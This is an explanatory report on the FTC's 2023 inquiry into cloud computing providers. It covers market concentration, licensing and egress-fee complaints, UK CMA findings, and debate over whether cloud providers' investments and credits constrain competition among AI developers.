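# The FTC's 2023 Inquiry into Cloud Computing and Competition in AI

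## What the FTC asked in March 2023, and why

On 22 March 2023, staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the agency that enforces federal competition and consumer protection law, published a request for information on the business practices of cloud computing providers. These companies rent out servers, storage, networking and software over the internet, and the largest are Amazon, Microsoft and Google. A request for information is a public call for comments. Responding is voluntary, and the FTC does not accuse anyone of breaking the law by publishing one. The agency's Office of Technology, Bureau of Competition and Bureau of Consumer Protection ran the inquiry jointly. They held a panel of outside experts in May 2023, received 102 comments, and published a staff summary that November. In January 2024 the FTC ordered Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI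 to supply information about deals between cloud providers and AI developers, and its staff reported on the answers a year later.

### What a cloud provider sells

Abby Kearns, a technology executive who spoke at the May panel, described the cloud as "just somebody else's data center" (FTC, 2023). A company that runs its own data centre has to buy, install, power and cool its servers. FTC staff explained in a blog post accompanying the request for information that a cloud customer can get virtual servers from a provider within seconds, without knowing anything about the physical machines.

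Alex Gaynor, then the FTC's deputy chief technologist, described to the panel three layers of cloud services. Infrastructure as a service (IaaS) provides basic components such as servers, storage and networking. Platform as a service (PaaS) gives the customer less flexibility but a more integrated product with more built in. Software as a service (SaaS) is a complete tool, such as an email program that runs in a web browser. Gaynor warned that the boundaries between the layers are blurred and that many providers sell all three. This matters for competition because a company with a strong position in one layer may be able to use it to win customers in another.

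The layers sort cloud services but do not separate them from ordinary computing. For that Gaynor named three features:

- Resources are elastic. A business that is busiest at weekends can start extra servers on Friday afternoon and shut them down on Monday morning.
- The provider bills by use. A customer who runs a server for three minutes pays for three minutes, and without this the elasticity would be worth much less.
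- Customers control the service through software. Cloud services have APIs (interfaces through which one program gives instructions to another), so the weekend business can write a program that adds and removes the servers by itself.

Gaynor said these were an engineer's rules of thumb, not a formal market definition. The distinction matters because a market share means little until someone defines the market.

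### Who held the market

Amazon started the modern cloud business in 2006 with Amazon Web Services (AWS). Kearns dated the real migration of corporate computing to about 2016, when software designed for the cloud matured. In 2023 the FTC staff quoted a projection of $576 billion in worldwide cloud spending for that year. Infrastructure is the smaller part of that total. According to Synergy Research Group's *Q1 Cloud Spending Grows by Over $10 Billion from 2022* (2023), customers spent $237 billion in the year to March 2023 on IaaS, PaaS and hosted private cloud (infrastructure that a provider runs for a single customer). The rest of the total is presumably mostly SaaS.

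By Synergy's measure, the three leaders together had 65% of the world market in the first quarter of 2023, with Microsoft at 23% and Google at 10%. Synergy said only that Amazon was within its usual range of 32–34%, but TelecomTV's *Cloud services market grew by $10bn year on year in Q1* gives 32%, which fits the total. Gartner (2023), another research firm, counted only IaaS and found Amazon further ahead, with Google fourth, just behind the Chinese company Alibaba. The most recent figures are Synergy's for the third quarter of 2026, which Haranas (2026) reported that November in *Cloud Market Share Q3*.

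| Figures from | Market measured (worldwide) | Period | Market size | Amazon | Microsoft | Google |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gartner | IaaS only | 2022 | $120.3 billion (year) | 40.0% | 21.5% | 7.5% |
| Synergy Research Group | IaaS, PaaS, hosted private cloud | Q1 2023 | $63.7 billion (quarter) | 32% | 23% | 10% |
| Synergy data in Haranas | Cloud infrastructure services | Q3 2026 | $168 billion (quarter) | 26% | 19% | 16% |

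Amazon's share fell over those three and a half years and Google's rose. Microsoft's apparent fall is mostly due to an accounting change. In 2024 Synergy moved some revenue from Azure, Microsoft's cloud, into the SaaS category, which lowered Microsoft's infrastructure share, according to a footnote in Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Growth Surge Continues in Q3* (2024). On the new basis Microsoft had 20% in the third quarter of 2024, and it has lost about one point since. The market doubled in size over those two years and remains concentrated, though slightly less so, as the three companies' combined share fell from 64% to 61%.

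These numbers may mislead for two reasons. First, they are worldwide, while the FTC's concern is the United States, where Chinese providers such as Alibaba and Huawei are presumably much weaker and the American companies' shares correspondingly higher. Reuters' *US FTC seeking information on cloud providers' market power* (2023) described the US business as dominated by four companies, the fourth being Oracle, but gave no percentages. Second, cloud computing may not be a separate market, a question Gaynor had avoided. NetChoice (2023), an industry group, told the FTC that it is not, only one of several ways for customers to meet their information technology needs. If that is right, a provider that raised its prices would lose business to companies' own data centres as well as to other clouds, and a 32% share of "the cloud" would overstate its power. How far it is right depends on how easily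 customers can return to their own data centres, which the FTC staff were trying to find out, among other things.

### Why few companies enter

Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC in 2023, opened the May panel by describing the barriers to entry. A new provider needs land, data centres, equipment, and the means to operate and secure them, and it has to pay for most of this before it has customers. Khan added that the incumbents are large technology companies that have been investing for decades and benefit from their existing customers. Kearns also stressed the capital cost.

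Neither speaker estimated the cost of entry, but later events suggest that the barrier is high and that a company with enough money and a specialty can overcome it. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, grew its quarterly cloud revenue from almost nothing to more than $1.5 billion in about two years, according to Synergy Research Group's *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion*. By late 2026 SpaceX, with its AI subsidiary xAI, had 3% of the world market, and CoreWeave and Anthropic had 2% each. John Dinsdale, Synergy's chief analyst, told Haranas that many of the newcomers would find it very hard to make a profit. None of this was visible in March 2023, when the question was why the same few companies kept the lead.

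### What the FTC can compel

The FTC used a request for information, which no one is required to answer. Respondents could choose which questions to answer and could stay anonymous. Their comments would be posted on a public website, so the staff told them to leave out anything confidential. That excluded much of the best evidence on a provider's conduct, such as negotiated contracts and internal pricing documents.

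Companies must answer an order under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act (a "6(b) order"). The law, published by GovInfo, lets the Commission require reports or written answers to specific questions from most kinds of business, though not from banks. An overview of the FTC's powers, revised in July 2025, describes the process (FTC, 2025). A company can petition the Commission to limit or cancel the order. If the company fails to comply, the Commission can send a notice of default, and after thirty days the company owes a penalty for each further day. The Commission can also go to court. It may use 6(b) orders for broad studies with no specific law enforcement purpose, as it did for a 2016 report on companies that make money by asserting patents, and it may publish parts of what it collects where that serves the public interest.

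A law enforcement investigation starts from a possible violation and is normally confidential. The Bureau of Competition can issue subpoenas for documents and testimony, as well as civil investigative demands, which can also require written answers. If a recipient refuses, the Commission can ask a federal court to order compliance, and defying that order is contempt. Once the Commission has "reason to believe" that a company is breaking the law, it can issue a complaint, hold a trial before an administrative law judge and order the company to stop, or it can ask a federal court for an injunction. By contrast, a request for information or a 6(b) study produces only information, and the Commission would still have to bring a case or write a rule before any provider had to change its conduct.

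Lawyers for the industry nonetheless saw the March request as a possible first step toward further action. Albertson, Newby and colleagues, in *Launch of Public RFI Signals FTC Scrutiny of Cloud Computing Industry*, thought the FTC might use the answers to focus later investigations or write rules. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC Seeks to Weigh In on Competition, Data Security in Cloud Computing* named exclusive deals and tying (selling one product only with another) as conduct that could draw enforcement, and suggested that the answers might shape the agency's merger reviews.

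### Three subjects and twenty questions

The staff blog post gave three areas of interest: single points of failure, security, and market power.

A single point of failure is a component whose breakdown stops the whole system from working. The staff pointed to recent outages that had knocked out large parts of the internet for hours, and to a Treasury Department report in which banks and other financial firms worried that an incident at one big provider could spread through their whole sector. On security, the FTC had already brought cases against customers of cloud providers, including the alcohol delivery service Drizly and the education company Chegg, accusing them of carelessly protecting data they kept in the cloud. The staff now asked whether the providers' own designs make mistakes likely, and who is responsible when data leaks. On market power, the staff suggested that customers with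 few alternatives might have to accept worse contract terms, that complicated prices make providers hard to compare, and that the design of some services might make it difficult to leave.

FTC staff said their interests were similar to those of authorities in the United Kingdom, France, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea, and of other US agencies, all of which had recently looked into cloud computing. Albertson and colleagues add a European Commission probe of Microsoft's licensing terms. European cloud providers had complained about discounts for customers who ran Microsoft's Windows Server on Azure instead of a rival's cloud, and Microsoft revised its terms in response.

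The FTC's *Solicitation for Public Comments on the Business Practices of Cloud Computing Providers* contains twenty questions, ten on competition and ten on security. Staff also asked specifically about healthcare, finance, transportation, e-commerce and defence.

The competition questions begin with how the layers work and whether providers invest enough in research. The more pointed ones come after that:

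- What do providers do to "enhance or secure their position" in a layer, and do those that operate in several layers use one to entrench themselves in another?
- Can customers negotiate their contracts, or do they face take-it-or-leave-it terms, and how much does the customer's size matter?
- What incentives do providers offer customers to buy more from a single provider, and do they link, tie or bundle their cloud services with other products? (To bundle is to make two products cheaper or better when a customer takes both.)
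- Have pricing practices made it easier or harder for customers to understand and control their spending?
- What happens to competition when providers sell products based on open-source software, which anyone may use and modify, and how have recent licence changes affected this?
- What stands in the way of a company that wants to compete with one individual service, such as a hosted database, and what does it cost customers to switch software, use several clouds or move their data?

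Only some of these questions are neutral. Asking what practices providers use to entrench their position, for example, assumes that they do. Albertson and colleagues read this group of questions as reflecting a suspicion that large providers favour their own products and use contracts to keep customers.

The security half covers what customers check before choosing a provider, what providers tell them, whether providers warn customers who have left personal data exposed, and how contracts divide responsibility for protecting data and responding to a breach. It gives very little space to single points of failure, although they are prominent in the blog post. In Question 11, the FTC asks how far parts of the economy depend on "a small handful of cloud service providers", but it asks only about the effects on data security, not those of an outage.

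Comments were originally due on 22 May 2023. When the FTC announced the 11 May panel, it extended the deadline by thirty days, to 21 June, so commenters had almost six weeks after the panel to respond.

### The one question about AI

AI appears in only one of the 20 questions, question 9. The staff asked which products or services cloud providers offer that are "based on, dependent on, or related to artificial intelligence (AI)", and to what extent those products are "dependent on the cloud provider they are built on", or whether they are "cloud-agnostic", meaning able to run on any provider's cloud. They also asked how the use of AI affects "competition among cloud providers today and into the future".

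AI got about as little space in the publicity around the request. The press release listed it as one of six sample topics, and the blog post mentioned it once, to say that chatbots and similar technologies would add to demand for the cloud. ChatGPT had been out for almost four months by then, so the subject was not obscure.

The last part of question 9 treats AI as something that might change competition between Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Only the part about dependence on a provider touches on the reverse possibility, that those companies' hold on computing power might determine which AI developers can compete, and it does so indirectly. No question mentions the supply of AI chips, or the investments that cloud providers were making in the AI developers who rented their machines.

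## What the public comments said about cloud providers' practices

On 16 November 2023, FTC staff published a short summary of the 102 comments and the May panel. Most of the comments were about competition, and three complaints came up most often: software licences that cost more on a rival's cloud, fees for moving data out, and discounts tied to minimum spending commitments. The staff gave no counts, writing that "many" commenters mentioned licences, "a number of" submissions mentioned data fees and "some" mentioned minimum spending. They did not endorse any of the complaints.

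### Software licences that cost more on a rival's cloud

Commenters told the FTC that some providers' software licences make it more expensive to use a rival's cloud, particularly for customers moving existing software off their own machines. A company that has run the same business software on its own servers for years usually wants to keep it when it moves to the cloud. Suppose it has already paid for its licences, and the software's maker would rent it servers for $300,000 a year while a rival would charge $270,000. If the company can reuse its licences only on the software maker's cloud, and would have to spend $60,000 on new ones to use the rival's, then the rival's offer costs $330,000 in total and the rival loses the business despite its cheaper servers.

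At the FTC panel, Frédéric Jenny, an economist and former vice chair of the French Competition Authority, distinguished "integrated" providers, which sell both business software and infrastructure, from "naked" providers, which sell only infrastructure. An integrated provider with a strong position in software may be tempted to use that position to win infrastructure customers, partly to stop anyone from growing large enough in infrastructure to challenge its software.

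Jenny said that in 2019 Microsoft began requiring users of Office 365, its productivity software, to buy their licences again if they stored their data on another company's cloud. He said Microsoft gave no technical reason for this. He also said that Oracle's licensing restrictions could make its database software ten times as expensive on another provider's infrastructure. When Microsoft lost a bid to supply infrastructure, he said, it would sometimes offer the customer Azure for free with their next licence renewal.

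Jenny disclosed that CISPE, a trade association of European cloud infrastructure providers that compete with Microsoft, had commissioned the study behind his testimony. He drew on research and a customer survey, and said the Oracle figure was something he had been told. He accepted that some restrictions may have technical reasons, and said a competition authority's job is to separate those from obstacles that serve only to build market power.

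Microsoft has said that some of its products do not work fully on rival clouds because the underlying technology differs, according to Bloomberg's *FTC Ratchets Up Microsoft Probe, Queries Rivals on Cloud, AI* (2026). That difference could explain why a product works less well on Amazon's cloud, but it is hard to see how it explains a higher price for the same licence.

The best check on Jenny's claims about Microsoft is *Cloud services market investigation* (2025), by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). The CMA examined wholesale prices and estimated profit margins, the kind of confidential material the FTC had told commenters to leave out. It found that Microsoft has significant market power in several products, including Windows Server and the database SQL Server. Microsoft can charge Amazon and Google more for some products than it charges some of its own cloud customers.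 Customers who already own licences cannot, in most cases, take them to Amazon or Google. The CMA concluded that these practices reduce competition in cloud services.

CIO Dive reported that Microsoft said the CMA "misses the mark again" and was ignoring a dynamic market with record investment. Microsoft did not address the price differences in its reply.

 The CMA's licensing findings cover only Microsoft and only the UK, so they leave the Oracle claim untested.

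### What regulators did about Microsoft

In November 2024 the FTC opened a broad antitrust investigation of Microsoft, according to Fortune's *Microsoft faces broad antitrust investigation from U.S. FTC* (2024). FTC lawyers had already spent more than a year informally interviewing Microsoft's competitors and business partners. The interviews had therefore begun by November 2023, when FTC staff summarised the public comments, and the comments may have informed them.

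Information about the scope of the FTC's Microsoft investigation comes from anonymous sources, because such investigations are confidential. Bloomberg reported that the agency's first demand to Microsoft sought information going back to 2016, and that most of the questions were about licensing, with about a third on Microsoft's AI business. In early 2026 the FTC sent civil investigative demands to at least half a dozen of Microsoft's competitors. It asked for evidence that Microsoft makes Windows, Office and other products harder to use on rival clouds, and for information on how Microsoft bundles AI, security and identity software into those products. ProPublica had earlier reported on how Microsoft used bundling, beginning in 2021, to expand its business with the US government.

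The investigation began under Lina Khan and continued under her successor, Andrew Ferguson. As of February 2026, the FTC had not made a final decision, and no complaint against Microsoft or closure of the case has been reported since.

The UK has gone further in public. In July 2025 the CMA's investigators recommended that its board consider giving Amazon and Microsoft "strategic market status" in cloud services, which would let the authority impose rules on their conduct. In March 2026 the board chose a narrower course, set out in the CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software*. It accepted voluntary changes from both companies on data fees and technical compatibility. It saw no material progress on Microsoft's licensing, and announced a case about Microsoft's business software instead of pursuing the cloud cases. Macfarlanes' *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations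 raises questions* called the decision not to pursue those cases a surprise.

The new case opened on 14 May 2026, and the CMA must decide by 13 February 2027 (CMA, *Microsoft’s business software ecosystem*, 2026). On 16 October the CMA proposed to designate Microsoft. The proposal covers operating systems for personal computers and servers, productivity and security software, and relational databases (Woollacott, *Microsoft’s business software practices under scrutiny by UK markets regulator*, 2026). Designation would allow the CMA to require changes to licence terms, but would not itself change them.

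### Egress fees

An egress fee is a charge for moving data out of a provider's cloud. In May 2023 Amazon's price for storing data was 2.3 cents per gigabyte per month, according to Albrecht and Manne (2023), in *Response of the International Center for Law & Economics*. A customer with 10,000 gigabytes would have paid $230 a month at that price. Suppose, for illustration, that sending data out cost 9 cents per gigabyte:

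- Moving everything to a rival once would cost $900, or about four months of storage. For many companies this would be a small part of the cost of switching.
- Keeping the data with Amazon and sending all of it to a rival for analysis every month would cost $900 every month, almost four times the storage bill.

So the same fee can be a minor obstacle to leaving and a serious one to using two clouds together.

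Salil Deshpande, a venture investor on the FTC panel, said that data has "gravity". Once a company's data is in one cloud, the company has a reason to put more applications there, because moving the data elsewhere is expensive. Deshpande also complained that Amazon's cloud charges customers to move data between zones when they use another company's service, but not when they use Amazon's own. He had disclosed investments in companies that the big clouds' practices help and in others that they harm.

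The defence of data transfer fees is that moving data costs the provider money, which Deshpande acknowledged. Abby Kearns added that developers can write applications that run on any cloud, though she agreed that large amounts of data remain expensive to move. Neither compared the fees with the providers' costs, which is necessary to judge the defence.

The CMA found that egress fees discourage customers from switching clouds or using several. The fees most affect smaller customers and those who store a lot of data relative to their total cloud spending. The CMA also found technical barriers that would remain if the fees were abolished. Providers' services have different features and interfaces, and staff trained on one cloud may not know another.

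Amazon and Microsoft have since changed their terms for UK customers. Under the March 2026 package, they agreed to drop egress fees for at least 180 days once a customer decides to move at least one service, and to lower them for customers using several clouds, according to the CMA. They also agreed to connect their data centres directly. Microsoft's *Working constructively with the UK CMA to support customer choice* (2026) confirms that its changes are for UK Azure customers, so American customers did not benefit from this agreement.

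By October the CMA thought the companies could do more, according to its *Business software and cloud services* (2026). In November it asked cloud developers for evidence about access-control systems and Kubernetes, open-source software for running applications across many machines.

### Committed-spend contracts

In a committed-spend contract, which the FTC calls a minimum spend contract, a customer promises to spend at least a certain amount with one provider in return for a discount. Some commenters said these contracts push customers to buy everything from that provider, even where a competitor has a better service.

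Suppose a customer has promised to spend $10 million in a year, and a rival offers to do $2 million worth of the work for $1.5 million. What the customer saves depends on how much it needs in total:

| | Customer needs $10m of services | Customer needs $12m of services |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Buys everything from the first provider | $10m | $12m |
| Moves $2m of work to the rival | $11.5m | $11.5m |

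The customer that needs $10 million still owes the full amount after moving the work, so accepting the rival's cheaper offer raises its total bill by $1.5 million. It would save nothing even if the rival charged nothing. The customer that needs $12 million saves $500,000 because the work it moves was above the minimum. The effect of a commitment therefore depends on how close it is to the customer's total needs and how soon it expires.

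Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, raised concerns about these discounts before the CMA did, according to Computer Weekly's *The CMA anti trust investigation into AWS and Microsoft explained*. The CMA agreed that the contracts are widespread and can affect where customers place their work. But it found that other providers can compete against them profitably, and concluded that they do not harm competition in their current form. The discounts also lower customers' bills, and a ban would presumably put those savings at risk.

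### Critics and defenders

In the comments on licensing, industry groups tended to make the accusations and public-interest groups tended to deny them.

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, mostly suggested further questions for the FTC to investigate, such as which financial incentives and contract restrictions providers use to keep customers on their systems (Conner, 2023). The American Antitrust Institute (AAI), which advocates for stronger antitrust enforcement, submitted an economic analysis of the cloud market's structure and evolution.

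Two industry groups that otherwise described the market as highly competitive made the sharper accusations. NetChoice called some providers' attempts to lock in customers the "single greatest threat to cloud competition". The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) accused "legacy" software companies of making customers buy software again to use it on other clouds, charging support fees that do not fall when usage does, and using audits to keep customers from switching.

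Both groups have an interest in this distinction. Amazon and Google are members of both, and CCIA told the CMA in 2026 that its members compete with Microsoft. CCIA also relied on Jenny's 2021 study for its licensing complaint, so its comment and Jenny's testimony should not count as two independent pieces of evidence.

Albrecht and Manne, of the International Center for Law & Economics, argued more broadly for leaving the market alone. They pointed out that Amazon's storage price had fallen by more than 80% since November 2010, and that Amazon cut prices faster from early 2014, when Microsoft had begun posting its own prices online. This is decent evidence that competition mattered in those years, but weaker evidence about 2023. Albrecht and Manne also cited an industry estimate that Amazon's average price for on-demand computing rose 23% in 2022, though they doubted the method.

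### Is the cloud a separate market?

Like NetChoice, the other two defenders argued that the cloud is not a separate market. CCIA cited a Gartner figure that less than 10% of worldwide IT spending in 2021 went to the public cloud. Albrecht and Manne gave estimates of 7% and 12%.

These percentages are inconclusive because total IT spending includes things like laptops, which nobody buys as a substitute for a cloud server. The test is still how easily customers can go back to their own data centres. The defenders' argument is reasonable for companies that have not yet moved to the cloud, since they can stay where they are, but it is much weaker for companies that have closed their data centres and rebuilt their software around one provider's services.

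The CMA found that Amazon and Microsoft had earned returns substantially above their cost of capital in cloud services for years. If customers' own data centres were a close substitute for the cloud, competition from them should have pushed those returns down. The CMA's evidence is about Britain and the rest of Europe, but it is a more direct test of whether they are a close substitute than the cloud's share of IT spending.

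The defenders' other main argument was that customers already use several clouds. Frank Nagle of Harvard Business School told the FTC panel about a 2022 survey by Statista, a data company, in which 80% of companies used Amazon's cloud, 80% used Microsoft's and roughly 40–50% used Google's, so at least 60% must have used both Amazon's and Microsoft's. CCIA cited a similar figure from the software company Flexera, which found that 70% of cloud customers used more than one public provider. Nagle disclosed that his research funders include GitHub, which Microsoft owns, but said none of them has a final say over the work.

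These surveys count companies rather than spending, so a firm that runs nearly everything on Amazon and one small database on Azure counts as a user of both. The CMA found that even large customers tend to concentrate their spending with one main provider, that using several is uncommon among small and medium-sized customers, and that fewer than 1% of customers switch provider each year. Low switching might just mean that customers are happy, but together with the barriers the CMA documented, it suggests that having accounts with two providers does not make it easy to move work between them. This is consistent with Nagle's view that the cloud had not yet become a commodity like petrol, though he thought infrastructure was the layer most likely to become one.

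### Outages and security

Some commenters warned that a failure or attack at one large provider could spread through the economy, while another pointed out that resilience also depends on how customers set up their systems. FTC staff reported agreement among commenters that the cloud can be more secure than a company's own servers, especially for small businesses. But several commenters wanted safer default settings. They also complained that providers and customers often do not know which of them is responsible for a safeguard, so neither puts it in place.

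### How much weight the comments can bear

The 102 commenters were not selected to represent cloud customers. Companies and groups with a grievance or a business interest had the most reason to write, and commenters did not testify under oath or face questions from the other side. The number of complaints about a practice is therefore weak evidence of how many customers it affects, and no evidence of whether it is illegal.

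The comments are useful for deciding what to investigate because they describe how particular contract terms work. An agency that can demand documents can check whether those terms exist and what they cost. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority did much of that work for the UK market. It found harm from egress fees and Microsoft's licensing but not from committed-spend contracts, although commenters had complained to the FTC about all three. FTC staff did not try to sort the complaints this way. They ended their summary with open questions, including whether there were signs that cloud markets were "functioning less than fully competitively".

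## How computing power became a question about AI competition

One of the twenty questions in the March request was about AI, but AI was one of five topics at the FTC panel on 11 May 2023. Steven Weber, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and a partner in a consulting firm, introduced the topic. He disclosed that technology companies had given money for his research, and said his firm was not working for any company directly affected by his remarks. Weber called AI the leading application shaping competition in the cloud.

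### Weber's argument about cloud credits

Weber started from what the cloud had done for earlier startups. At Berkeley, he said, people used to joke that a student with a master's project and a credit card could start a company, because Amazon would rent out all the infrastructure. He wanted the same for small companies working on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. His argument for why it might not happen goes roughly like this:

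1. Building AI takes a lot of computing power, a lot of data, and feedback from users that developers can learn from.
2. All of these have economies of scale, which reinforces the tendency of the cloud business towards a few very large companies.
3. Cloud providers would rather not compete on raw computing capacity alone, so they look for closer ties to AI developers. Some invest in startups through cloud credits, which the startup can spend only on the investor's own cloud.
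4. The startup builds its models on that provider's systems, and the two develop together.
5. It becomes harder for the startup to run its models efficiently on a competing cloud.
6. AI divides into "walled gardens", closed systems that do not work with one another.

Weber expected the result to be slower innovation and higher prices, with a risk that the whole field gets stuck on an inferior technology.

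Credits matter more to AI companies than to most startups because computing is such a large part of their costs. Weber mentioned an estimate, which he thought came from Gartner, that AI startups spend about 80% of the capital they raise on computing. Suppose a startup raises $100 million and plans to spend $80 million of it on computing, and a rival cloud provider offers the same computing for $60 million. If the investor paid entirely in cash, the startup can accept the offer and save $20 million, but if the investor provided $80 million in credits and $20 million in cash, the startup can't afford it.

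That effect ends when the credits run out. Weber's conclusion depends on the technical adaptation, which lasts longer. Similarly, he said that cloud providers designing their own chips may be efficient but could force a small company to commit to one cloud from the start.

Weber gave no example of a startup that had wanted to move and could not. He also did not say what moving would cost, or how much of the money going into AI startups came as credits. The 80% figure was second-hand, and it measures how much startups spend on computing rather than whether they could buy it elsewhere. His historical comparison could also count against his argument, because the web did not split into a Netscape web and an Explorer web, as people in the 1990s had feared. Weber credited government policy, open-source software and open protocols for this, and said that AI did not yet have these in place.

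His argument also leaves out competition before the deal. If several cloud providers want to invest in the same startup, the startup can bargain for cash or for the right to use other clouds. This competition helps well-known startups more than obscure ones, and it helps less if all the providers offer similar terms.

### Replies from the panel

Weber called the investments "absolutely prescient and smart business", but he objected to credits that were tied to one provider, unlike the money an ordinary venture investor would put in.

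Salil Deshpande replied that bundling is a problem across the cloud business and not specific to AI, though AI would make it worse. He considered bundling more serious than the treatment of open-source software, which he had come to discuss. On this view, credits are a new version of an old practice, similar to the committed-spend discounts that commenters complained about.

Frédéric Jenny agreed that bundling was important but warned that customers sometimes want bundles. He said nobody wanted the version of Windows that Microsoft had to offer without its media player. Jenny thought competition economists lacked a good method for telling harmful bundles from useful ones. Credits raise the same difficulty, since a startup that needs computing power may be happy to receive its investment in that form. But the startup's satisfaction does not show that the arrangement is harmless, because the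 harm Weber described would fall partly on rival clouds and on later users of AI.

Abby Kearns pointed out that IBM and Verizon had spent billions on their own clouds, but customers had chosen others. She was unsure where customer choice ended and anti-competitive conduct began. Frank Nagle asked whether the cloud might be a natural monopoly or oligopoly, a business in which companies have to be huge to be viable, and called this "a very unresolved question". If the cloud is one, banning cloud credits might free some startups to shop around but would not give them many more clouds to choose from.

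Weber himself gave the most hopeful reply at the end of the session. In the previous few weeks, developers had begun discussing smaller models that could run outside the big clouds, as well as open models, including one that had leaked from Meta. If small models proved good enough, startups would need much less computing power, and the first step of the argument would be false. Weber said that any conclusion the panel reached "might be different six months from now".

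### The FTC takes up the argument

Lina Khan had already made the broader point in a guest essay in the *New York Times* on 3 May. *Lina Khan says that decades-old lessons from IBM could guide the way* (Bove, 2023) reports that Khan wrote that a few powerful businesses control the "necessary raw materials" for AI, including cloud services, computing power and large stores of data. Khan worried that AI could entrench the large technology companies, and offered two precedents for acting early. The government sued IBM in 1969, and under that pressure IBM began selling its software separately from its hardware, a change Khan credited with "trillions of dollars of growth". A later case led to the breakup of the telephone company AT&T.

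Bove also cites a study that found telecommunications patents rose 19% between 1981 and 1990, after being flat or falling in the previous decade. That is some evidence for Khan's view of AT&T, though much else changed in telecommunications in those years. The bigger problem is that the precedents involve single dominant companies. IBM had 70% of the computer market and AT&T had a monopoly, while even Amazon had well under half of the cloud market. To apply the argument to AI, Khan would also need to explain why several large, competing companies would do similar damage.

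On 29 June, eight days after the comment period closed, FTC staff published an article called *Generative AI Raises Competition Concerns*. ("Generative" AI produces text, images or other content.) It describes three inputs that a developer needs:

- Data. Established companies have years of data from their own users and better tools for collecting more. The gap may be widest in fields such as healthcare and finance, where little data is publicly available.
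- Talent. Few engineers have the skills, and companies may try to hold on to them with non-compete clauses, which stop employees from moving to a rival.
- Computing power. New companies usually rent it from cloud providers. The staff wrote that these services are expensive and that only a handful of firms offer them, "raising the risk of anticompetitive practices". A footnote at this point refers to the cloud inquiry.

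Pre-training, which creates a general model from scratch, takes far more computing power than fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model to a particular task and can sometimes run on consumer-grade chips. But a company that wants to fine-tune needs a base model, so it has to work with the owner of one, pay to build its own, or use an open one. FTC staff thought a few incumbents might control the best base models. They said much would depend on how good the open models became.

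The open image-generation models that appeared in 2022 were an encouraging example. They quickly overtook the proprietary models that inspired them, and nearly anyone could run them on cheap hardware. FTC staff also warned that a company can release its software openly to attract users and close it later.

Weber worried mainly about startups that take a cloud provider's money and then cannot leave. In the article, FTC staff also worried about startups that have no such deal. A company that sells both computing power and AI products, for instance through an exclusive partnership with a developer, might favor itself and its partner over other AI companies that rent its machines. It might also bundle new AI tools with products that customers already use, or charge high egress fees to keep AI developers from leaving.

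Whether this kind of discrimination works depends on the customer's alternatives. A startup that gets poor service from one provider can go to another, but it may have nowhere to go if computing power is scarce or if all the large providers have AI businesses to protect. The staff cited press reports that a shortage of AI chips had led Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle to limit what customers could rent. They did not report any case of a provider favouring its own AI products, and wrote throughout about what companies "may" or "could" do. Their one example of antitrust enforcement was about chips. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, dropped its $40 billion purchase of the chip designer Arm in 2022 after the FTC challenged it.

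### What commenters said about AI

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, made the most detailed case for concern. In *Comments on the Business Practices of Cloud Computing Providers*, Vipra and Myers West (2023) argued that concentration in cloud computing and concentration in AI reinforce each other. Large models need computing power that only a few companies own, and those companies put their profits into chips and models that strengthen their position. OpenAI had turned to Microsoft, and DeepMind to Google's parent Alphabet, because neither could supply enough computing power for itself.

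Vipra and Myers West also argued that during a shortage cloud providers have an incentive to reserve chips for their own models and for companies they have invested in. They cited a press report that Microsoft was rationing AI hardware among its own teams. The report is good evidence of scarcity but not of favouritism, because the rationing affected Microsoft's own teams.

They were more pessimistic than the FTC staff about open models. The largest model built by academics alone used only 1% as much computing power as the largest industry model. They wrote that most open development consisted of fine-tuning models pre-trained with a large company's resources, and that developers still needed the cloud to run the results. The 1% figure is one of the few measurements in the debate, but it compares universities with industry, so it is weak evidence about open models from companies such as Meta,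 which can pay for their own computing.

The institute wanted the FTC to consider separating the largest cloud businesses from their AI models, which would remove the incentive to favour their own products. Its comment lists only benefits, although AI developers that relied on a cloud provider's investment would presumably have to find the money elsewhere. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2023) asked for less, urging the FTC to investigate anti-competitive behaviour by the dominant suppliers of cloud services for AI.

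In a comment for the Center for American Progress, Adam Conner described the chip shortage and raised questions that nobody outside the companies could answer. He asked whether a new company with enough money could buy the chips it needed. He also asked whether cloud providers ran their own AI on the machines they rented to customers and, if so, how they divided the capacity. Conner noted that some new cloud companies had appeared to meet the demand, but that large providers were using their cash to buy up spare capacity. Microsoft had just signed a deal with one of the newcomers, CoreWeave, that could be worth billions of dollars.

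However, Vipra and Myers West cited a report that Nvidia might be giving CoreWeave and another small provider, Lambda Labs, preferential access to its newest chips. This would help small clouds compete with the large ones, which were developing their own chips. But Vipra and Myers West thought it might itself be anti-competitive, because it could reward companies for not designing chips that compete with Nvidia's.

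Other commenters thought the cloud was making AI more competitive. Albrecht and Manne estimated the cost of training Meta's largest language model, which used 2,048 Nvidia chips for about 21 days. Buying the chips at $10,000 each would cost more than $20 million, while renting them from Amazon for those three weeks would cost about $2.4 million. Renting is much cheaper for a company that trains a model only occasionally, and without the cloud many small companies could not train one at all.

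The cost advantage of renting shrinks with use, and on these numbers it disappears after about six months of continuous work, ignoring electricity and buildings. Conner pointed out that answering the queries of millions of users can take more computing power in total than training the model did, so a successful developer may need the machines all year. More importantly, although renting is cheaper than buying for a short job, the comparison does not show that the rental market is competitive or that a developer can easily switch providers.

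Albrecht and Manne also pointed to ChatGPT, which came from a "relatively unknown company" and reached 100 million users in two months. This is a fair reply to the claim that newcomers cannot succeed in AI, but OpenAI had the backing of a cloud provider, Microsoft. NetChoice's comment cited Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI in January 2023 as an example of AI and cloud services coming together.

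CCIA argued that cloud providers give businesses and AI startups access to computing that would otherwise be extremely expensive. It described Amazon and Google services that let customers choose between the provider's own AI models and those of other companies. These services give buyers of AI more choice, but they are weaker evidence that developers have choice, since developers may depend on the same providers for both computing power and customers.

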